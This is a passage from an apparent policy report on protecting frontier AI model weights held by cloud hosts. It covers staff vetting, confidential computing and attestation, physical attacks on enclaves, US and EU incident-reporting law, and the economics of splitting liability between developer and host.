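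Vetting for SenL-5 includes a detailed personal disclosure, interviews with the applicant and references, and a new check every 13 months. According to the draft, private companies cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and developers may need the government's help. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely employers can monitor staff. A host with sites in several states or countries might be unable to apply exactly the same checks at each one.

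Vetting also has to continue after someone is hired. In almost 40% of cases in which employees were convicted of taking information, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, according to a US Defense Department report cited by RAND. A developer will rarely meet the host's technicians, so it relies on their colleagues to notice such behaviour and on the host to pass on the warning.

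The draft is less clear about who would certify a shared site. It lets a company's chief security officer or the site's security manager accredit a Red Zone, but lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. In a rented building, the developer and the host would have to agree whose officer signs. The developer would either have to rely on the organisation it wants to check or need authority over the host's building and staff to sign for itself. An outside accreditor would avoid both problems, and could also check whether escorts stay with their visitors.

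### A data centre built for one purpose

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a new kind of building rather than rules for existing ones. A secure inference data centre would run trained models while protecting them from the most capable states. Inference means using a trained model to answer questions.

The design divides the system into strictly separated parts. Some of the connections between them use data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods, mathematical checks that a design behaves as intended, for the most critical components. The building would contain only the features it needs, leaving an attacker fewer ways in.

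In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was not yet possible. The 2026 report says that developers could build a secure inference data centre with existing technology. This is feasible mainly because the new design allows only limited connections, fixed software and entry by a few people. Because of these restrictions, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not as a replacement for ordinary cloud services.

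A purpose-built site would put fewer strangers near the weights, but it would still need people to repair it. If a cloud company owned the building and a developer owned the model, they would have to decide who employs those people and who can overrule them. The SL5 Task Force's access rule could partly settle this by applying the same vetting to both companies' staff.

NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026) also examines threats and security gaps in buildings designed for AI. If hosts and developers adopted common requirements, a developer could compare hosts before signing a contract, and a host would not have to meet a different standard for every customer.

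### What a host with many customers would give up

A cloud company uses its machines efficiently by moving them between customers. RAND's SL3 measures would stop it from putting weights on a machine shared with another organisation, and SL4 would require a separate room. Suppose ten customers each need up to 100 machines, but never more than 700 in total at once. Giving each customer a separate room would take 1,000 machines, about 43% more than the 700 needed for a shared pool.

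The host would also lose flexibility in its staffing. A Red Zone staffed around the clock would need two authorised people for all 168 hours of the week, or more than eight full-time employees before allowing for holidays or illness. If only a few technicians had the highest clearance, repairs might have to wait until an escort was free. The host could save staff by putting several customers' machines in one zone, but then each developer would have to accept people working near its weights on behalf of a rival.

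Shared equipment is a further difficulty, because a building's power, cooling and fire protection usually serve many customers, and the people who maintain these systems need to go almost everywhere. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled how to isolate the systems between Red Zones. Separate cooling for each customer would be expensive, while a shared system would let one contractor's visit affect every customer.

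Some of the host's other customers, such as European banks, can demand unrestricted access to inspect suppliers of critical services. A Red Zone would admit their inspectors only with an escort. The host could keep the banks' machines in another part of the building, but if that part shared a management network or power supply with the Red Zone, the inspectors might still have a legitimate reason to examine equipment inside the zone.

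The developer would also have to make sacrifices. RAND's SL4 measures limit how much data can leave the protected machines in a year, perhaps to 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 137 megabytes a day. At six characters per word, including the space, this allows roughly 230,000 answers of 100 words each day. A popular public service would quickly exceed that. The developer could run copies at more sites, but each site would need the same rooms, guards and vetted staff.

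A large host could avoid some of these costs by reserving a whole building for one developer and running its ordinary cloud elsewhere. It could recover the expense through a long contract, much as a port authority does when it leases a terminal. Smaller developers could not fill a building, but they might share one, as intelligence agencies share secure rooms. They would need to agree on who employs the escorts and whether one developer's staff could ever accompany a technician to another's machines.

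## Shutting the host out: keys, attestation and confidential computing

Vetting and escorts limit who gets near a developer's weights. The developer can also make the weights unreadable to the people who do, so it has to trust the host less.

A shipper can lock a container and keep the key, and the terminal can still lift, stack and release the container because none of those jobs requires seeing inside. A host can store an AI model in much the same way, but running the model is like assembling the goods in the container without looking at them.

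Customer-held keys protect the weights in storage. Confidential computing, which isolates data inside the hardware, extends some of that protection to when the model is running. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what it is running, determines which machines get the key.

### Keys for a stored model

Encrypted weights are useless without a key, which is a secret number. Developers often encrypt the weights with one key and then encrypt that key with a second. A key service holds the second key and applies rules about who can use it. The developer can then leave the encrypted weights on the host's disks.

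How far this shuts out the host depends on where the key service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design by a security company and the developer of Claude, considers three places:

| Location of the key service | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The host's cloud, in the developer's account | Easy to set up, sometimes with built-in support for attestation | The host could technically use the key, and so could an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account and changes the rules |
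| A machine the developer controls elsewhere | The host cannot change the rules | The developer has to build and protect the service, and requests cross an outside network |
| Inside the protected hardware that runs the model | The key never leaves that hardware | It is hard to build, partly because some protected environments have no permanent storage |

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require the key service to run inside the protected hardware.

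A customer that "manages" its keys may therefore only be writing rules for a key stored on the host's machines. According to CoreWeave's documentation, customers of its object storage can manage their own encryption keys. A developer should find out who operates the machine that holds the key before relying on such a feature.

The key service can also log every request to unlock the weights. If the service runs outside the host's systems, this gives the developer a record that the host does not control. For a particularly dangerous model, the developer could keep the service offline and connect it only when a machine needs to load the weights.

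Encrypting stored weights does not protect other copies of them. If the developer trained the model on ordinary machines and left a readable checkpoint behind, a thief can steal that instead. A thief can also take the encrypted weights and keep them in case the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption years later.

### Why the weights must be readable during use

A model produces answers by multiplying and adding numbers. Suppose one small part of it has the weights 0.4 and −0.2 and receives the inputs 5 and 3. The machine calculates:

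0.4 × 5 + (−0.2) × 3 = 1.4

An ordinary chip needs the unencrypted weights to get this result, because multiplying their encrypted versions would produce nonsense. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not yet practical at the scale and speed that AI models need. The weights must therefore be readable somewhere whenever the model runs.

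On an ordinary rented machine, the host's virtualisation layer can read the memory that holds the weights. Confidential computing creates a protected environment that neither this layer nor the machine's main operating system can read. The processor encrypts the environment's memory and turns off debugging tools that could reveal its contents. This protection is meant to hold even if an attacker controls all the software outside the environment.

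GPUs are separate from the main processor, so protecting only the main processor would leave the weights exposed once they moved to the GPU. A GPU with its own confidential computing features can receive encrypted weights and decrypt them in its private memory. If the GPU lacks these features, engineers can give the protected environment exclusive access to it, but the weights then travel between the two chips unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement is "not airtight".

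Big models spread their weights across several GPUs, so the links between the chips need protection too. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says some Blackwell systems can protect up to eight linked GPUs. A model that needs more than eight would require other protection for the remaining links.

NVIDIA also reports that models ran at up to 98% of their normal speed with the protection on. At that speed, a developer would need about 1,020 protected machines to do the work of 1,000 unprotected ones. The figure is a best case from a company that sells the chips, and NVIDIA says the slowdown is greater when the GPU receives its work in many small pieces.

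### From measurement to key release

Before a machine can decrypt the weights, the key service has to establish what the machine is running. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The developer makes a list of approved software. Each entry is a measurement, a short code calculated from the software's contents. Changing even one character of the software produces a different code.
2. The host starts a machine, and the hardware measures each piece of software as it loads.
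3. The program that will run the model contacts the key service, which sends back a random challenge. The challenge works only once, so nobody can reuse an old reply.
4. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurements, the challenge and the public key. This statement is the attestation.
5. The key service checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the measurements with the approved list.
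6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the program with the matching private key can open it. If anything differs, the service sends no key.
7. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected environment and begins to answer requests.

The temporary keys stop an impostor from forwarding a genuine machine's attestation and collecting a usable key in return. According to NVIDIA, the exchange normally happens once, at start-up, so it does not delay each answer.

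Attestation shows only that the machine is running approved software, and the developer may have approved something unsafe. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* gives the example of an approved program with a data-export function. The program would pass every check and could still send out the weights.

The parties also need to know that the approved program matches the source code they reviewed. If the host builds the program, the developer cannot rule out a hidden function that reveals the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a build process that always produces an identical program from the same source code, so that each party can build it separately and compare the results.

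The developer also has to keep the list up to date. If engineers find a flaw in an approved version and forget to remove that version from the list, an attacker could run it and receive the key.

### What companies offer and what they plan

In October 2026 CoreWeave announced its Zero Trust AI Framework, a set of six protections intended to give customers control over access to their models and data. They are at different stages:

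| Protection | What CoreWeave describes | Status at the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption keys | Customers protect stored data with keys from a system they already operate, which can be in another cloud | Offered |
| Support access | Customers approve access by CoreWeave's staff for a specific job, and it ends when the job does | Offered |
| Attestation | Customers can require evidence about a machine before releasing a key to it | Offered |
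| Data in use | NVIDIA's confidential computing covers processors, GPUs and the links between them | Planned, starting with selected bare machines |
| Customers' data and models | CoreWeave does not use them to train or improve its own models | A commitment about its conduct |
| Network traffic | CoreWeave encrypts data crossing its main network | Offered |

CoreWeave's remote keys are an improvement over keys on the host's own machines. But the framework did not yet protect weights in use, when customer-held keys no longer help. CoreWeave expected to receive one of the relevant NVIDIA systems in the last quarter of 2026, but it gave no date for turning on the protection. The commitment not to train on customers' data is worth having in a contract, although CoreWeave says security "cannot rest on" promises of this kind.

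Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes how a developer could build its own version. In this design, a small program called a loader is the only software that can read the weights, and the rest of the system sends it encrypted requests. Engineers can change the rest of the system often without endangering the weights, and they have much less code to inspect for leaks. The loader runs only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed after several engineers reviewed the code.

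This was early research, and Anthropic said it was too soon to know which features it might offer. It also said that methods for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established, and that until they were, it would rely on its hosts to secure the data centres and the virtualisation software. Anthropic said this a month after introducing its ASL-3 protections. The statement supports Habryka's view that the hosts' physical security mattered to the promise, but it does not show whether that security was good enough.

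Other companies have announced protections for cases where the host might also be a rival. In October 2026 Google Cloud began a private preview of OpenAI's models, and Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026) lists confidential computing among the features Google planned to add. A few months earlier, Apple announced that some of its private AI service would run on Google's servers. Apple keeps a verifiable record of every Google machine in the service, and its devices accept only software Apple has approved. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026), the protections were not yet complete in June, and Apple planned to add the rest during beta testing.

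Apple's system is mainly meant to protect users' data, not model weights, as is Model Vault, a service from the Canadian developer Cohere. Model Vault added confidential computing in September 2026 and hides customers' prompts and the model's responses from both Cohere and the cloud provider. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported that Cohere also planned to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors could check it for leaks. A developer comparing such services should check whether they protect model weights as well as users' data, because a service can hide every prompt from the host without hiding the weights.

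In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked using confidential computing for key parts of AI systems fourth among the field's most important tasks, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Developers can already buy some of the components, but these rankings suggest that much work remains.

### An attacker with physical access

The main objection to confidential computing is still that commercial designs mostly exclude physical attacks, which a host is well placed to make.

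In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access defeat the protections in current Intel and AMD processors without expensive equipment. SC Media reported that the researchers also found the attack could undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection. Neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix, because both considered such attacks outside what their products are meant to stop. Intel confirmed in its security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), that the research did not change its position.

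The attack can also expose the keys that sign attestations. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* points out that a key service cannot distinguish a genuine signature from one made with a stolen signing key. The service could therefore send the model's key to a machine with no working protection, even though every check had passed.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, argued that physical access is exactly the threat these protected environments are supposed to address. That criticism is fair if a developer adopts the technology because it distrusts the host company itself, but less damaging if the developer mainly worries about remote intruders or careless administrators.

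Suppose 500 of a host's employees can log in to the machines remotely and another 30 can open the racks. If the protection works as designed, none of the 500 can read the weights without a new flaw or help from someone with physical access. The host can monitor the other 30 with cameras and require them to work in pairs. An intruder with an administrator's stolen password would also need an accomplice in the building. However, the risk does not fall in proportion to the number of people, because a determined spy would concentrate on the 30.

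A related weakness is that attestation normally identifies the software and the type of chip but not the building. A dishonest operator could run a genuine chip in an unguarded building and tamper with the machine freely. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) propose adding a second signed statement, from a security chip that the cloud provider has certified. Their method ties both statements to the same physical machine, so a customer can tell that the machine is in the provider's data centre. They built a working version on Google Cloud.

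This helps against an operator who only pretends to use a reputable cloud, but it still relies on the provider to protect the building. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a provider would lose more from reputational damage than it could gain from tampering. That assumption is reasonable for most customers' data but weaker for a leading AI model.

*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) mentions another option, in which an outside body certifies the site and confirms that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Sensors would detect anyone who opened a machine. This option better suits a developer that distrusts its host, because the host would no longer vouch for itself. The certifier would need to return regularly, since someone could tamper with a machine after an inspection.

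For now, the host still has to guard the building, and if it fails, the cryptographic evidence can also become worthless. RAND's top two security levels call for protected environments that resist physical attacks, which is more than Intel and AMD promise.

### The chip maker as a third party

A developer that uses confidential computing also has to trust the chipmakers. NVIDIA, for example, puts a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture and runs a service that checks attestations. The developer relies on NVIDIA to have created the key securely, to have written sound firmware and to run the service honestly.

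Cohere's *Security Model* says that customers do not have to trust Cohere or the cloud provider to keep their prompts confidential, but do have to trust the makers of the processor and GPU, as well as Intel's attestation service. Some of the low-level software is also closed to outside inspection, so customers cannot check it for flaws, although attestation can confirm that it is genuine and which version it is.

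A developer may still prefer this arrangement. A chip maker normally has no staff in the host's data centre, and a host's administrator would need a flaw in the chip maker's product to read protected memory remotely. Under the ordinary arrangement, the administrator's own access might be enough. But a serious flaw in a widely used chip, unlike a careless guard, affects every data centre that uses the chip. A developer that spread its model across three hosts could be exposed to the same flaw at all three if they used the same chip.

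### Five duties before and after

The table compares an ordinary rented machine with one that combines customer-held keys, attestation, and confidential computing on both processor and GPU:

| Duty | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding the building | The host does it | The host still does it, because physical tampering can defeat the other protections |
| Vetting remote administrators | The host does it, and a dishonest administrator may be able to read the weights | The host still does it, but an administrator should be able only to disrupt the service |
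| Managing encryption keys | The host often runs the key service, under the developer's rules | The developer runs the key service and has to keep it working |
| Patching firmware | The host installs updates and may need the developer to accept a restart | The host installs updates, and the developer has to approve the new versions |
| Disposing of disks | The host does it, and the developer relies on a record of their destruction | The host still does it, but a lost disk should contain only encrypted weights |

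The host keeps four of these duties, though mistakes in three of them become less dangerous to the weights. The developer takes on more work. If its key service fails, machines that restart can't load the model. The developer could run a back-up key service elsewhere, but would then have to protect both.

Patching requires the host and developer to cooperate more closely than before. If the host installs an urgent firmware update overnight that the developer has not approved, each machine that restarts will fail the check, and the model could be offline by morning. The developer could avoid this by approving every update immediately, but it would then get little benefit from the list of approved versions. It would be better for the host to announce updates in advance and try them on a few machines while the developer checks the new measurements. The contract would also need a faster procedure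 for emergencies.

Faults also become harder to diagnose, because the protected environment turns off the tools engineers normally use to look inside a failing program. A host's support team might ask the developer to restart the machine with those tools enabled. The developer should make sure its key service does not release the key in that mode, since anyone using the tools might be able to read the weights.

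Under confidential computing, a host can still stop the model by disconnecting the power, blocking the network or refusing to start the machine. It can also see when requests arrive and how large they are, even if it cannot read them.

### When the customer's building is the host

So far the developer has been keeping its weights in a cloud provider's data centre, but some of its clients want to run the model on their own premises. A bank, for instance, might want this so that its customers' records never leave its building. The bank is then the host, and the developer has to worry that the bank will copy the weights.

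Google already offers its Gemini models this way. IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) reported in April that clients could try Gemini on their own premises, on NVIDIA chips with confidential computing. In July, Google said Indian companies could run Gemini entirely within their own infrastructure, with its supporting services cut off from the public internet, according to The New Indian Express' *Google localises Gemini AI for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India* (2026).

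NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides control of such a site between the parties. In the bank's case, the developer would supply the encrypted weights and the approved software and set the conditions for releasing the key, but would have no access to the bank's stored data or logs. The bank would decide who could use the model, where its answers could go and how long to keep records, but would never receive readable weights or the key. Whoever ran the machines would be responsible for keeping them available.

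The bank also has reason to distrust the developer, whose software handles the bank's customer records. NVIDIA's guide does not claim that confidential computing protects against malicious software from the developer or a program that logs too much. The bank could ask for an independent review of the code. It should also control the network connections out of the protected environment, so that a leaking program cannot send the records elsewhere.

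In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this kind of arrangement. A manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and specifies which software and hardware evidence the key service must accept. Both the model's builder and the custodian, which runs the key service, sign it. The process for releasing the key is similar to the one described above.

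The standard also requires the machine to renew its permission at regular intervals. If the permission lapses, the machine must stop serving the model and erase the key. A developer could therefore withdraw access after delivering the weights, which it could not do if it had handed over a readable file.

If the renewal interval is 24 hours and the developer withdraws permission because the bank has broken the contract, the model could run for almost another day. If the connection to the key service fails for two days, the model will stop even though the bank has done nothing wrong. A one-hour interval would limit misuse but make the service much less reliable.

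A site with no outside connection cannot renew through a distant key service, so the service would have to be on the bank's premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the model's owner loses its assurance if another party controls the key service and only software rules protect the key. The on-site service would therefore need its own protected hardware.

The Weight Custody Manifest is still a developer preview, and its specification has not reached version 1.0. OPAQUE says it has run the key exchange on an NVIDIA GPU and on AMD and Intel servers. The public tests show much less, because their 91 cases use artificial hardware evidence and do not check GPU signatures. Imran Siddique, an OPAQUE executive who wrote the Agentic AI Foundation article, describes the tests as a check on the reference software, not an independent certification. He also cautions that a program's record that its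 permission has ended does not prove that it has erased the key from memory. A developer would need to test the standard on the client's machines before sending valuable weights.

The physical objection is strongest here because the party that might want to copy the weights also controls the building. That party could work on a machine for months without the developer knowing. A client running one model for its own use also has no cloud customers to lose if it is caught tampering, whereas a cloud provider could lose thousands. A bank would still have to consider its regulators and reputation, but a foreign government agency might be much less concerned about either.

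A developer could limit the damage by sending such clients only models whose theft it could tolerate, perhaps older or smaller ones. For a more valuable model, it could require sealed cabinets, post its own guards at the site and make unannounced inspections. A European bank can already demand the right to inspect a supplier that runs a critical service. A developer that sends its weights to the bank would have to negotiate a similar right to inspect the bank's data centre.

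## Who answers for a loss: current law and the economic arguments

If a thief copies a model's weights from a rented data centre despite the guards, keys and protected hardware, a regulator may ask why nobody prevented the theft or reported it sooner. The developer may seek compensation from the cloud provider, and anyone the stolen model harms may sue both. American laws on advanced AI place the duties to prevent and report theft on the developer. European law also regulates the cloud provider, through separate rules that do not mention model weights.

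### California and New York name the developer

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, places duties on a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (full text in AGORA's public archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that only rents out machines therefore has no duties under the Act. Google does train such models, but a frontier developer has to report incidents involving "its" models. Google would apparently have to tell California about a theft of Gemini's weights but not about a theft of Claude's from the same building.

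Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". This wording avoids the dispute over who counts as an insider because it covers a host's technician either way. However, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to a California State Assembly analysis, so developers decide how much protection to promise.

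A developer that promises too much could be penalised for its host's mistake. If its framework states that only authorised people can reach the machines and the host leaves a door open, the developer may have broken its own framework. The state's Attorney General could then seek up to $1 million per violation from the developer but nothing from the host. That risk might lead a cautious developer to promise less in its framework.

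California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to tell the state if a foreign government copied its model and used it quietly for research.

The Act also protects some employees who report dangers, but only from retaliation by a frontier developer. A host's technician who reported a theft would need other laws for protection from the host. The public can also report incidents, so a host can voluntarily report what it knows.

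New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, defines developers and reportable thefts as California's law does, but sets higher penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

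The New York Act does not give victims a new right to sue, and it preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for a harm. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) interprets this as letting companies limit their liability by pointing to what third parties controlled. A developer could therefore blame its host for the harm a stolen model caused. The provision covers only harm, injury and damage, so it would do little to excuse a late report.

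The New York Act requires only large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement, so its fine for failing to file probably doesn't extend to hosts. The wording leaves some doubt, because the state can fine "any person" who operates a large frontier model without filing, and a cloud company that offers a developer's model through its own platform arguably operates it.

The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would change which thefts the government learns about by requiring developers to report any unauthorised access to model weights within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. The duty would still fall on developers. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

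### What Europe asks of developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission released a code of practice in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can also show compliance in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement begins on 2 August 2026.

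The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, is much more specific than the American laws. Each developer must set a goal that names the attackers its security should stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. The chapter describes the outside group as equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access. It defines insider threats by access to sensitive resources, without mentioning the employer, so a host's technician could well count.

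A developer cannot carry out many of the listed measures alone in a rented building:

| What the code asks of the developer | What the developer needs from its host |
|---|---|
| Keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights | A list of backups and replacement disks that the host's systems create |
| Encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a security chip | Machines with a suitable chip |
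| Decrypt the weights only into temporary memory | Settings that stop a crashing machine from saving that memory to disk |
| Use confidential computing where appropriate | Processors and GPUs that support it |
| Admit only required staff to the data centre and inspect it regularly for unauthorised people and devices | Control of the doors, and either inspections by the host or permission to inspect |

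The code allows a developer to replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. It lists the developer's digital infrastructure as one possible reason, which a developer that rents its facilities could cite. The developer must explain the substitution to the EU's AI Office, so it cannot leave the building's security to the host without explanation.

The security commitment lasts until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights, so it covers a model already on sale. California and New York both refer to "unreleased" weights without defining the word. Excluding the private weights of a commercial model would make little sense, since those are the copies most likely to be on rented machines.

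The code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable for public safety, because a thief would gain no new capability. The developer could still lose money, and would have to protect itself against that loss through its contract with the host.

### What Europe asks of hosts

NIS2, the main EU cybersecurity law, binds hosts. It was adopted in December 2022 and directly covers cloud providers and data centre operators. *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* extends the rules to data centres that are not part of a cloud service, so they also apply to a company that rents out only space and power.

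Hosts must take security measures appropriate to the risk, including vetting staff, controlling access, protecting the physical surroundings of their systems, using encryption where appropriate and managing risks from suppliers. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be personally liable for failures. For the most important companies, member states must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A host with a turnover of €100 billion could face a fine of €2 billion, about 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation by a developer.

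After a significant incident, the host must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) specifies which incidents are significant. For a data centre, they include any compromise of physical access, so the host must report an intruder in the server hall even if he takes nothing.

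Whether the theft of a customer's weights is reportable depends on which test applies. One test covers the theft of trade secrets, but only the host's own. Another applies if the host could lose more than €500,000 or 5% of its turnover, whichever is lower. Compensation to customers counts towards this loss, so a contract that limits compensation also reduces the loss counted under this test. The most useful test covers malicious breaches of the confidentiality of data "related to the provision of" the service. Weights stored with a cloud provider probably fit that description, although the regulation does not mention customers' files.

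NIS2's duty to notify customers is weaker. A host must, where appropriate, notify customers of significant incidents that are likely to harm the provision of its service. Copying weights leaves the service running normally, so a host could report the theft to the authorities and argue that this provision did not require it to tell the developer. The authorities can order a host to inform customers about a serious threat, but they would first have to realise that the developer did not know.

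### When the reporting clock starts

Each reporting deadline starts when the developer learns of an incident, and in a rented data centre the host may learn of it first. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The EU code allows five days to report a theft of weights, whether or not the theft has injured anyone.

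Suppose a host discovers on 1 March that a thief copied a developer's weights, and the stolen model has already been involved in an attack that injured people. All the rules would then apply. The table compares a contract that gives the host one day to tell the developer with one that gives it 30 days:

| Rule | Who reports | Latest report if the host takes one day | Latest report if the host takes 30 days |
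|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, early warning | Host | 2 March | 2 March |
| New York | Developer | 5 March | 3 April |
| EU code | Developer | 7 March | 5 April |
| California | Developer | 17 March | 15 April |

With the slower contract, New York might hear about the theft 33 days after the host discovered it, without either company having broken New York's rule, because the contract allows a long delay before the short legal deadline starts.

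If the host gives early notice but writes only that it has seen "unusual access" to a machine, the developer may not know whether New York's reporting period has started. It would have three days to find out, using logs that the host holds. The EU code also asks for the dates of the incident and the chain of events that led to it, although the developer can note in its first report that some facts are missing. California and New York also require the developer to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

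Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* advises businesses to consider whether their contracts for buying AI should include incident notification. A developer has even more reason to include this in its contract with a host. The contract should require notice when the host first suspects a breach, since confirmation can take weeks. It should also specify what the notice must contain, require the host to preserve its logs, and let the developer pass the information to regulators. A host that already must warn European authorities within 24 hours could reasonably promise its customers notice within the same time.

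### The cheapest cost avoider

These laws mostly assign duties to whoever built the model or runs the data centre. Economic arguments start from cost instead. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should aim to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. It should therefore place the loss on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, whom he called the cheapest cost avoider. The argument from control in port law depends on who is able to act, and Calabresi's test adds what acting would cost.

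Suppose that a theft of weights would cost $1 billion, and that it succeeds if either the host's or the developer's protection fails. Each has a 4% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the other. The chance of a theft is:

1 − (0.96 × 0.96) = 7.84%

The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the cost, is $78.4 million a year. For $5 million a year, the host can install better door controls and monitoring that reduce its own chance of failure to 1%. The chance of a theft becomes:

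1 − (0.99 × 0.96) = 4.96%

The expected loss falls to $49.6 million, so spending $5 million saves $28.8 million. If the developer would have to spend $15 million to achieve the same reduction, perhaps by posting its own guards, the host is the cheaper avoider and should do the work. The developer might be the cheaper avoider for closing a former engineer's account, which it can do in seconds.

In practice, neither party may know enough to make this comparison. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed asking which party is best placed both to weigh the costs of accidents against the costs of avoiding them and to act on the result. The host knows what guards and sensors cost, but the developer has a better idea of what the weights are worth. A host that thinks it is protecting an ordinary $10 million file will make the wrong choice even if it wants to minimise the total cost.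 The developer could correct this by telling the host which security category its model belongs in, without revealing how the model works.

### When both parties have to take care

Finding the cheapest avoider works best when one precaution by one party is enough, but a data centre usually needs precautions from both the host and the developer. If the host had to compensate the developer for the whole $1 billion, the developer would have little financial reason to protect its own accounts. Likewise, the host would have little reason to improve its doors if the developer bore the whole loss.

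Splitting the loss equally only partly solves this. The host would bear $500 million, so its share of the $28.8 million saving would be $14.4 million. It would still spend $5 million on the better doors, but it would not spend $20 million on them, even though the two parties together would save more than that. The developer would make the same calculation about its own precautions. No division of the loss can make each party bear all of it.

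John Prather Brown's *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973) showed how a negligence rule can avoid this problem. The law sets a standard of care, and a host that falls short of it pays for the whole loss. If the standard included the $20 million measure, a host that skipped it would face an expected bill of $78.4 million, so it would pay for the measure. It would then owe nothing for a theft, and the developer would bear the remaining risk. If the developer could spend $20 million to cut its own chance of failure from 4% to 1%, its expected loss would fall by $29.7 million, so it would take care too.

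This solution works only if a court can decide what the host should have done and whether the host did it. That may be easy with a broken fence, but if somebody copied model weights a year ago, the logs may be gone. The investigation into Microsoft's stolen signing key never established how the thieves got it. A host has less reason to meet the standard if it expects that no one will be able to prove it was at fault.

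### Weak links and careless partners

Two parties' precautions can also combine in different ways. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian distinguished systems whose reliability depends on total effort, on the best single effort or on the weakest one. A fence around a terminal is a weakest-link system, because an intruder will climb the lowest section however high the rest is.

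A well-informed thief can turn a data centre into the same kind of system by studying both parties and attacking whichever is easier. Suppose the chance of theft equals the higher of the two parties' chances of failure, and both are 4%. If the host alone spends $5 million to reduce its chance to 1%, the thief attacks the developer instead, so the chance of theft stays at 4% and the money is wasted. If the developer also spends $5 million and reaches 1%, the two save $30 million for $10 million. Neither wants to spend first unless it trusts the other to follow.

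In Varian's weakest-link case, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs determines how safe everyone is. A host whose contract caps its liability could easily be that party. The developer would then waste money by making its own security better than the host's. Real thefts probably fall between this case and the earlier one, since a thief may know something about both parties without knowing which will fail.

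Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied a related problem in *Interdependent Security* (2003). An airline that screens its own passengers' bags is still at risk from bags that arrive on connecting flights from a careless airline. The more danger comes from others, the less each airline gains by screening, so all of them may decide not to screen. Persuading a few important airlines to screen can sometimes lead the rest to do the same.

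The same effect appears in the original example, where failures are independent. If the developer had a 50% chance of failing instead of 4%, the host's $5 million measure would save $15 million instead of $28.8 million, because a theft would often happen anyway. But the effect is small when both parties are fairly careful. An improvement by the host raises the value of the developer's equivalent measure only from $28.8 million to $29.7 million, which would rarely be enough to persuade a developer to invest. For a reasonably competent host and developer, the division of the loss matters much more than this discouragement.

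### How a liability cap changes the host's decision

A liability cap is a contractual limit on what one party can recover from the other. Suppose the host's contract caps its liability for a theft at $10 million. The $5 million measure still reduces the chance of theft by 2.88 percentage points, but the host now saves only 2.88% of $10 million, or $288,000. The host will not spend $5 million to save that amount, even though the measure would prevent $28.8 million of expected losses.

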